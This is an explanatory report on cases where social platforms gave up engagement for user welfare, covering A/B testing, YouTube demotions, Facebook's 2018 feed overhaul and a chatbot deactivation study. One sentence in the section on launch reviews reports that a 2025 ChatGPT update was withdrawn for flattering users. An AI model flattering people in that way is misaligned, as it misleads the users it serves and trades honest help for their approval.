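# When platforms gave up engagement for their users' welfare: the cases, the role of competition, and what they suggest for AI labs

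## Engagement, welfare and what counts as a sacrifice

Online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube depend on people's attention, and most of their product changes are meant to hold more of it. Occasionally, a platform has made a change that it expected would reduce use, and has given its users' good as the reason. Platforms have made messages harder to forward, hidden the number of likes under a photo, and shown fewer of the videos that keep people watching. They have also measured the effects of similar changes and decided against them. AI companies now face a related choice between safety and growth, so the platforms' record is useful evidence about what firms do when restraint loses them users.

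An engagement metric is a measure of how much people use a product, such as time spent, visits, or daily active users (the number of different people who use it on a given day). User welfare is how well off people are as a result of using the product, according to their own considered judgement or measured effects on them. A sacrifice is a change that a firm expected to lower an engagement metric but chose anyway, giving users' welfare as its reason.

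### How attention becomes revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, charges most of its users nothing and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September. That is roughly 19 cents in advertising revenue per person per day.

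Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. The number shown depends on how many people visit, how often, and how long they stay. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at a 12% higher average price. Together, these increases account for the 28% rise in its revenue. If the number of ads shown were proportional to time spent, a 1% cut in time spent would cost Meta about $630 million a quarter. The true cost could well be lower, since a platform can fit more ads into each minute.

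Revenue is a poor measure of the work of a team responsible for one feature, because it also changes with the season and advertisers' budgets. Visits and time spent respond within days, and an A/B test, which gives a changed version to randomly chosen users, can show whether a single change caused the difference. Daily active users, sessions (continuous visits) and time spent are therefore the natural goals for such a team. Investors also see increases in these numbers as good news. Meta (2025) told them that its recommendation systems had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads in the third quarter of that year.

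### Why more use can leave people worse off

Maximizing engagement would be harmless if people only did what they wanted to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest would have welcomed more salad, but may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

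Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2", and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but with probability *p* each item hooks the impulsive self, and the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The expected length of a visit is

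1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the expected net benefit to the reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the benefit falls below zero, the user stays away altogether. The following example uses illustrative values of *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Content | Items per visit | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer (*q* = 11/12, *p* = 0) | 12 | 6 |
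| More moreish (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 2/3) | 12 | 3 |
| More moreish still (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Any further | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column. Twelve items per visit may mean that users are better off than before or that they have lost two-fifths of the benefit, and the platform cannot tell which from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user gains nothing. The platform in the model wants to make its users happy and merely treats their behaviour as their preference, so the result does not depend on greed.

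The model assumes that the reflective self is a better judge of a person's good than the impulsive one. This is disputable, since some people disapprove afterwards of evenings they enjoyed. The model also doesn't imply that spending less time is always a gain. Where gripping content is also better content, some moreishness can raise welfare, and a cut in time spent then leaves users worse off. In the last row of the table, users quit outright when a product pushes them too far, so a firm may trim its most compulsive features simply to keep them, which may not be a sacrifice.

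Use and welfare can also diverge when people have no inner conflict, since they may join a platform only because everyone else is on it. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, discusses this situation. According to Deseret News (2026), the same report describes a sample of US college students, most of whom wished that social media platforms did not exist but used them because others did.

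### What happened when researchers paid people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports the standard experiment on this question. The researchers paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks up to the US midterm election of November 2018. They recruited with Facebook ads for a study of "internet browsing", to avoid attracting people who already had views on quitting, and 2,743 users got as far as a price offer. Each user first named the smallest sum they would accept to go four weeks without Facebook. A computer then revealed an offer it had already picked at random, which was $102 for about a third of them and nothing for almost all the rest. Anyone who had named less than the offer was to deactivate their account and receive the full offer. Because the sum users named did not affect the offer, nobody could gain by misstating their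 own price.

The comparison covers the 1,661 people who would have left for less than $102. The researchers randomly chose 580 of them to be paid to leave, and the other 1,081 served as the control group. The researchers checked the treated accounts about four times a day and found them deactivated 90% of the time. Only 24 people failed to finish the final survey.

Leaving the platform freed about an hour a day. People said they spent it offline, partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people), with the clearest improvements in life satisfaction, anxiety, depression and happiness. That is 25–40% of the effect of a typical psychological intervention such as self-help therapy. Happiness rose by 0.12 points from an average of 4.47 on a scale of 1 to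 7. People's answers to daily text messages asking how they felt at that moment showed no significant change. People also knew less about the news afterwards and held less polarised views on policy.

The effect on later use is less certain than the headline figure suggests. About a month after the experiment, the treated group reported spending 12 fewer minutes a day on the Facebook app, a drop of 23%. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's records, the drop was 8%, too small to distinguish from chance.

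In a sample weighted to resemble US Facebook users, the median participant wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Going four weeks without it lowered the amount people wanted for another four weeks by at most 14%, even though about 80% of the treated group thought the break had done them good. The potato-chip story fits these results, but so does the simpler idea that people value things a happiness survey doesn't capture, such as news of friends. Allcott and colleagues leave open which measure should count as welfare.

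Newer studies suggest that the average effect is smaller than earlier work indicated, and that people use the freed time differently. The largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The treated group received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the control group received $25 to stay off for the first week. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook, enough to move a median user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Software on some participants' phones recorded that Facebook use fell by 37 minutes a day but total app use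 fell by only 9, and that all the time taken from Instagram went to other apps.

Smaller trials have mixed results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten of them, with 1,491 participants, and found that depressive symptoms fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Another pooled analysis, reported by PsyPost, found that abstinence had no significant effect on positive emotion, negative emotion or life satisfaction. The 2020 study included more than ten times as many Facebook users as there were participants in May's ten trials, so its small positive effect is the best single estimate of what happens when one person leaves while everyone else stays. It cannot show what would happen if a platform changed for all its users at once. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) was originally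 titled *Why Small Experimental Effects of Social Media Use are Compatible with Large Real-World Effects*, and that claim is reasonable if the harm comes partly from everyone being on the platform.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have now applied the method to chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person, though their general emotional state did not measurably change. Most of them had been using the chatbot for work and errands, not for company.

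### Four tests

Four tests separate a sacrifice from an ordinary product decision.

A change counts as a sacrifice only if the firm expected to lose engagement. A drop that surprised everyone is a mistake, even if the company later calls it a sacrifice. The best evidence is an internal forecast or test result from before the launch, because public figures are too coarse to show small losses. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, puts the margin of error on its count of daily users at about 3%, which is as large as the year's growth it reported that autumn. A change that drove away 1% of users would not be detectable in that count.

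A firm must also have had a choice for its loss to count as a sacrifice. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health and agreed, among other things, to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Meta may lose young users as a result, but the settlement requires these measures. Cases in which a firm acts shortly before a law or a trial are harder to classify, and the dates matter a good deal.

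The firm must have given users' welfare as its reason for the change. The test relies on the public record rather than private motives, since a company can care about its users and also want to calm advertisers or regulators. The test also doesn't require that users ended up better off. If leaving Facebook altogether improves mood by 0.06 standard deviations, the benefit of changing one feature will usually be too small to detect.

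Rivals must also have been able to take the users. A platform whose users have no alternative risks little by annoying them, so its restraint is weak evidence about how competing firms behave. The phone records from 2020 suggest that Facebook and Instagram do run this risk, since other apps gain most of the time that the two lose. Meta keeps some of that time, though, because people who left Facebook spent 4 more minutes a day on Instagram, which Meta also owns.

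### Where the evidence comes from

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from company statements, leaked documents or court records, and each is biased in a different way. A company has the best data but also the strongest interest in looking good. It will announce a sacrifice, as Facebook did when it changed its feed in 2018, but may say nothing when it later reverses it. Leaked documents show what employees measured and argued about before anyone prepared a public version. But the leaker chose them, usually to expose something, and a memo may record one team's proposal rather than the firm's decision. Court records contain material that no company would release willingly, but the other side's lawyers chose the extracts.

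US school districts suing Meta allege that in 2020, in a study called "Project Mercury", the company and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then shelved the work (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Fast Company. People who believe that quitting will help them tend to report that it did. This objection is serious, and it applies to some degree to every experiment described above, since participants know whether they have left Facebook. It does not explain why Meta kept the result to itself. That same year, though, Meta was a partner in the election study, on terms that gave the outside academics the final say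 over the text and left Meta unable to block publication.

For the same reason, it is necessary to count the changes that firms refused. Suppose a platform tests ten protective changes, adopts the two that barely reduce time spent and drops the eight that would have reduced it by more than half a percent. Its public record would show two sacrifices and make it look generous. The full list would show roughly how large a drop in time spent the company would accept. Most adopted changes become known through the company that made them, and most refused ones through leakers and plaintiffs, so the known cases cannot be used to estimate how often firms choose welfare over use. They can show how large a loss a firm accepted in one case and refused in another.

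## How a company measures what a welfare change costs

An outsider who wants to judge whether a firm expected to lose engagement needs the firm's own test results and some idea of how far to trust them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. A company running that many tests needs a quick way to decide on each change, and quick decisions work much better for some changes than for others.

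### From proposal to launch

Suppose a team at a social media company proposes that the app stop sending notifications about posts by strangers, because users complain about the interruptions. The proposal starts at a disadvantage if the team also has a target for raising short-run engagement. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* describes such targets as common.

The team then runs an A/B test in which, for example, a random 1% of users stop getting the notifications and another 1% keep getting them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical test lasts between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less.

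The team would hope to find fewer complaints and fewer people turning notifications off altogether. It would also have to show that sessions, time spent and daily users, often called guardrail metrics, had not fallen by more than the company tolerates. With millions of people in each group, a loss of a few tenths of a percent in these metrics is easy to see, but a gain in well-being is almost always hard to see. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after one to six months. So the managers who review the proposal usually see a precise estimate of the lost engagement and a very uncertain estimate of the benefit.

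At the review, managers weigh the test results alongside things the test did not measure, such as maintenance costs or the company's reputation. Former platform staff writing in Lawfare dispute the common view that engagement alone settles these decisions, and Sigerson and colleagues also describe test results as one input among several. The managers can launch the change, reject it or ask for a milder version. Facebook's 2020 test of demoting harmful posts led to a milder version. AI companies also run A/B tests. OpenAI ran them on the 2025 ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew for flattering users.

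After a launch, the company may keep a small holdout group on the old version. Cunningham and colleagues report that these comparisons usually last 6 to 12 months, though some run far longer. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a study that followed a random set of Facebook users who received no ads in their feeds from 2013 to 2025. Engineers have to maintain the old version for a holdout, and the people in the group go without improvements, so platforms tend to reserve holdouts for their most important launches. When managers reject a change, there is no holdout, so nobody finds out whether the loss that led them to reject it would have lasted.

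### What a two-week test misses

A short test overstates the cost of a change if users come back after the test ends. People who get fewer notifications may open the app less at first, then more often once they learn that the remaining ones are worth opening.

It understates the cost when habits fade slowly. Someone who checks an app every morning will go on checking it for a while after it has become less interesting. Participants in the 2026 workshop reported that changes to ranking affect daily users with a half-life of about a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve with a half-life of 30 days, the share visible after *t* days is

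1 − 2^(−*t*/30).

That is 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

The break-even point is simpler to calculate when a loss later becomes a gain. If a change lowers time spent by *a*% for *T* weeks and then raises it to *b*% above its normal level, the platform breaks even *aT*/*b* weeks after the gain begins. In an invented example, time spent is 0.5% lower for 10 weeks and 0.2% higher from then on. The platform loses 10 × 0.5 = 5% of one normal week's use, then gains 0.2% of a week's use each week, so it breaks even after another 25 weeks, in week 35.

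The table sets this example beside a second invented change, which will eventually cost 1% of daily users and never recover.

| Weeks after launch | Habit fades: daily users | Users return: time spent | Users return: running total, as % of one week's use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.28% | −0.5% | −1.0 |
| 4 | −0.48% | −0.5% | −2.0 |
| 13 | −0.88% | +0.2% | −4.4 |
| 26 | −0.99% | +0.2% | −1.8 |
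| 35 | −1.00% | +0.2% | 0 |

At two weeks, the change that does permanent damage looks like the less harmful of the two. A holdout at six months would correct the mistake, but only if the company had launched the other change. The result also depends heavily on the size of the later gain. If it were 0.05%, the company would need 100 weeks of that gain to break even, and it may well have redesigned the feature by then.

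Another weakness of short tests is that they mostly sample frequent users. A person who opens an app once a month may not appear in a two-week test, and may react differently from someone who opens it daily.

### Ads and notifications

Google did some of the most careful work on slow effects because it had a commercial reason to know whether people who see a lot of poor ads learn to ignore ads. Its researchers call this ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary test for longer does not answer the question, because the learned effect is small and, over several months, the seasons and other updates to the system can shift the results by more.

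Their solution was a "post-period". One group of browsers received a new ad policy, usually for about three months, while another group received the old one. Then, in the post-period, both groups received the old policy. Since everybody now saw ads chosen in the same way, any remaining difference in how often the two groups clicked had to come from what users had learned.

This design gives no result until the months are over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a way to measure users' learning as it happened. Every day they drew a fresh sample of browsers and gave it the new policy for that day only. The fresh sample and the long-term group had the same policy that day, so the difference between their click rates showed how much the long-term group had learned so far. They tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and in each case the difference approached a new level along a roughly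 exponential curve.

Google acted on the results in 2011, when it changed its search ad auction to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile interface by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for the business, though they give no revenue figure. Google gave up ad clicks in the short term rather than visits, and it did so because it expected to earn more later.

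Three months may still be too short. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which the effects of a change in ad load could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Facebook's notification test is closer to the question of welfare. For more than a year, Facebook sent people in the test only the relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but by the end of the year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues give no percentages. Meta's own account, published in 2022, presented the change as a gain in both user satisfaction and app use. That makes the test weak evidence of generosity, although the company did keep it running through the months when time spent was down.

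Meta has since described why sending fewer notifications can benefit a platform. *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that models trained to win clicks may keep promoting the same creators and features until notifications feel like spam and people disable them. A click gained today can therefore leave the platform with no way to reach that user later. However, Meta (2022) explains that while many very active Instagram users would see the same stories without a daily digest, some people are active only because the notifications bring them in. If the company cuts notifications for these people, engagement falls and may stay down.

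Early test results can lead a platform to overestimate what it would lose by giving up a feature for its users' welfare. When Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon that signal something new, they raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain shrank to 2.5% in an experiment that ran for over a year. A company that decided against badges for its users' sake and looked only at the early figure would have estimated the loss in daily users at almost three times its later size.

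### YouTube's demotions

YouTube first chose to accept a drop in views in 2012, when it began to recommend videos by how long people watched, not only by whether they clicked. Cristos Goodrow, who led its work on recommendations, wrote on YouTube's blog in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. The stated goal was to give viewers more value, since a misleading title can get people to click on a video they don't want to finish. But YouTube was replacing one engagement metric with another, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it later reported higher retention, meaning more people kept coming back.

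In 2015 YouTube noticed sensationalist tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Goodrow has given two accounts of the effect on watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2017 book that quotes him as saying watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. His 2021 post mentions only an increase of 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, this is the clearest published case of a protective change that would have looked like a failure in a three-week test. The post doesn't give the size of the test or a margin of error, and Goodrow offered the figure while rebutting the charge that YouTube profits from bad videos.

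The best-known figure is for a different change, YouTube's demotion of "borderline" videos, which began in 2019. These videos come close to breaking YouTube's rules, such as videos claiming the moon landing was fake. Goodrow reported a 70% drop in US watch time for borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. A YouTube fact sheet gives this number without the word "borderline", which makes it sound as if most recommended viewing had disappeared.

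The possible loss was far smaller. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that borderline viewing from recommendations was well below 1%. If a 70% drop brought it under that level, it had been below about 3.3% before, so YouTube could have lost at most about 2.3% of viewing, even if nobody watched anything else instead. This ceiling is rough because it combines a US figure from 2019 with a general one from 2021. YouTube extended the demotion to every market by March 2021 and set a goal of keeping such views below 0.5%.

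YouTube's stated purpose was to protect viewers from misinformation. Goodrow openly acknowledged other motives. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, and the videos cause trouble with the press and policymakers. "Responsibility is good for business," he wrote. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that the company had introduced two new internal metrics in the previous two years, after a series of scandals. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described the aim as rewarding videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public, and answering the criticism that YouTube was addictive. Outsiders have had trouble checking the results, and Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* notes that little public evidence supports the company's figures.

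### Switching ranking off

Critics of platforms often ask for chronological feeds instead of feeds ranked by predicted engagement. Facebook tried something close to this in February 2018, when a researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) revealed the test from leaked documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the findings. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow. Engagement dropped significantly, but Facebook earned more from these users because they scrolled for longer in search of something interesting and saw more ads.

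Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook document on what appears to be the same test. According to the document, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The two accounts are compatible if people spent longer scrolling through the feed and less time on everything else. The choice of metric also matters a great deal, because a manager who looked only at ten days of revenue would have called the test a success.

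Longer tests found larger losses. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds, and over the next three months those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. These tests differ in design, so fading habits cannot explain the whole gap between 3% and 20%. But the Facebook test that found a 3% loss ended while time spent was still falling, so that figure is probably an underestimate.

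Switching ranking off is also a doubtful way to help users. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time-ordered feeds of 2020 raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because ranking includes quality filters as well as predictions of engagement. In leaked documents that Gizmodo published, a Facebook employee called the evidence that people prefer ranked feeds "extensive, and nearly universal".

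### Five other rankings

A platform that stops ranking posts by engagement can still rank them in other ways. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, without the platforms' help. They recruited 9,386 people who used social media on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension. The extension could rearrange, remove or add posts in their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds before the posts appeared on the screen. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, and 2,729 of the participants kept the platforms' normal feeds for comparison.

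Two of the rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth used political posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

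Averaged over the five rankings, active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't producing as much use as it could, since rankings designed for another purpose produced more on average. The exception was the ranking built on approval from both parties, which lowered time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit.

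The benefit to users is less clear. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being did not change, and people reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The added news and the stereotype-breaking posts caused most of that decline. The ranking that moved down insults and outrage did best of the five, reducing hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a statistically significant worsening of people's experience.

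Six months is long enough for most slow effects to appear. But the extension could not work on phones, where most social media use happens, and the sample leaves out anyone who removed the extension within a week. The experiment also could not show how people who write posts would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier rankings, though their own figures show a small cost for Facebook and Reddit.

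### What insiders know about quality and retention

Cunningham and colleagues based their 2024 paper on a workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed does, and they generally believed that also giving weight to quality brings people back even more. By quality they meant a score that depends on the post and not on who sees it, such as how likely the post is to be spam or clickbait. Many had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tend to have lower quality, which explains why a platform that starts using quality scores usually loses engagement at first.

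Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most penalised clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Microsoft found a similar pattern when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. People at first reworded their searches more, which looks like engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

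Surveys about single posts also provide information on quality. Five of the seven platforms used them, along with models that predict how people who weren't surveyed would answer. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2. Several said that predicted answers to at least one survey were associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has since found that the use of surveys in recommendations is "far from pervasive".

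Most participants at the 2026 workshop thought that a short-run loss rarely becomes a long-run gain, or the reverse. If they are right, a welfare change that lowers engagement at first is unlikely to raise it later. They suspected that published research exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals make better stories. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft looked through its own experiments and found none in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

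This is good evidence about ordinary product changes but weaker evidence about protective ones, because Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the few kinds where reversals are more common. Two months is also a short wait. Facebook published its notification result after a year, and the loss from removing its quality terms showed after two years.

The record is also biased, because platforms usually stop a test early if the first results are very bad, so they have little data on what happens after a large initial loss. The participants raised this as a statistical problem, but it matters just as much for judging how firms behave. If a protective change cut time spent by 2% in its first week, the platform would probably end the test before anyone could learn whether users came back.

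### Investment or sacrifice

A loss counts as a sacrifice only if the company expected it to last. If the company expected its users to return, the loss was an investment, even if they never did.

Investments of this kind still require patience. In the invented example, the platform breaks even in week 35, so a team with six-month targets would reach its deadline with the total still negative. But these investments are weak evidence of what a company will give up for its users, because a firm that cared only about money would also make them if it could wait long enough.

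Google's researchers described its cut in mobile ads as an investment. YouTube's demotion of tabloid content became an investment within three months, whatever the company expected in 2015. The 2019 demotion of borderline videos is harder to classify, because Goodrow reported how far viewing of those videos fell but not what happened to total watch time.

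## Facebook's feed from 2017 to 2025: what it gave up and what it took back

Unlike YouTube in 2019, Facebook has published an estimate of how much total use it gave up. On 31 January 2018 it told investors that it had cut the time people spent on its site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so that their time there would be better spent. It then made more changes to News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. By 2025, recommended video was central to the feed again.

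### Fewer viral videos

Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out the scientific case a few weeks earlier in *Hard Questions*, where they argued that social media helps or harms people depending on how they use it. In a University of Michigan experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. In research from Yale and UC San Diego, people who clicked on about four times as many links as average reported worse mental health. Facebook's study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less depression and loneliness, especially when they talked to close friends.

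This evidence is stronger for talking to friends than for watching less video. Of the three studies, only the Michigan one was an experiment, and it measured mood on a single day. Unhappy people may simply click on more links, and Ginsberg and Burke acknowledged that the causes were unclear. They also reported that people had to interact one-to-one to benefit, and that broadcasting status updates was not enough. Facebook took little account of this finding in its next ranking system.

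The cuts to video began in the last quarter of 2017, when Facebook changed its video recommendations and made other changes to what it called quality. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave the 5% estimate on an earnings call (The Motley Fool, *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript*, 2018). Facebook (2018) reported 1.40 billion daily users that day, so the loss comes to about two minutes per person per day, out of roughly 43. Facebook produced the estimate itself and gave no method or margin of error.

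Facebook also lost daily users in the United States and Canada for the first time. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, reported that the number fell by 700,000, or about 0.4%, to about 184 million. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said the quality changes had contributed to the fall and that he did not expect it to continue. When an analyst asked which changes were responsible, Zuckerberg declined to elaborate.

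Some of the decline might have happened without Facebook's changes. Nieman Lab noted at the time that two audience-measurement firms, Nielsen and Comscore, had already recorded a fall in the minutes Americans spent on the site. Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, said one could argue that Facebook was responding to a decline it had observed. If the 5% came from a comparison with a holdout group, an existing trend wouldn't explain it, because the trend would have affected both groups. But a trend could explain part of the fall in daily users, which Facebook attributed only partly to its changes.

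The lost time had also brought in relatively little revenue because, as Wehner explained, Facebook earned less per minute from passive video than from other use of the feed. Zuckerberg said that people who come across a viral video tend to skip it when an ad appears. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, called the effect on revenue "certainly not clearly negative". Revenue for the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, almost entirely because the average price of an ad had risen by 43%. The number of ads shown rose by 4%.

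Even so, this was Facebook's clearest sacrifice in these years. Before the announcement, Ginsberg and Burke had written that the company would reduce passive viewing even if some engagement metrics fell in the short term. No law required the change, although Facebook was under heavy criticism over Russian interference in the 2016 election. People who wanted viral videos could easily find them on YouTube. Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason, though he also expected the business to be stronger in the long run because people's time on Facebook would be worth more, rather than because the lost hours would come back.

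### How the new score worked

The 5% loss is often wrongly attributed to Facebook's better-known overhaul of News Feed, which it announced on 11 January 2018, after the quarter had ended. A report carried by WGBH noted that the published loss did not include the overhaul. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would show more posts from friends and family, more posts likely to start a conversation, and fewer posts from publishers and businesses, whose audiences would shrink. Zuckerberg again wrote that he expected time spent to go down.

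To carry this out, Facebook created a metric for how meaningful an interaction was, called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz published the metric's weights for the first half of 2018 in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, drawing on internal notes that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied and disclosed.

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad, angry) | 5 |
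| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. It then adjusted for how close the two people were, multiplying the points by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

The feed has to put posts in order before anybody reacts to them, so the ranking relied on predictions. In simplified form, a post's score for one viewer is

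score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where each *p* is the predicted probability that the viewer will interact in a certain way and each *w* is the number of points for that interaction. Suppose a friend posts a holiday photo that the viewer has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of commenting on. It scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. The same friend shares an article about immigration. The viewer has a 2% chance of liking it, a 5% chance of clicking "angry" and a 4% chance of writing a comment, so it scores 0.02 + 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.47. These probabilities are invented, and the real system used thousands of other signals. But they show how a post that the viewer is ten times less likely to like can score almost three times as high. Nothing in the points distinguishes congratulations from a five-word insult.

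Facebook chose the weights in little over a month. According to Metz, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and learned that they cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The company also analysed experiments in which some people saw extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts those people would write as a result, so the weights were partly based on what would get people to post more. A spokeswoman told Metz that "significant" internal and external research lay behind the metric and that Facebook had run three tests before launch. She also said the change was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares.

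### The decline in posting

Facebook had a reason to want more posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on Haugen's documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017. For years, people had been writing fewer original posts for their friends, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Some employees feared that users would eventually leave. Facebook's data scientists never established the cause of the decline, but they concluded that the amount of professional video in the feed was probably part of it.

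The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Zuckerberg publicly predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, but according to the documents, the company's internal goal was to reverse the decline in comments and get people posting again.

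The forecast was largely right. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found that time spent on Facebook had declined, the fall in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that called the metric "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts seem to conflict on time spent, though people could have spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on the site, for instance watching long videos. Either way, Facebook gave up one metric to protect others that it valued more.

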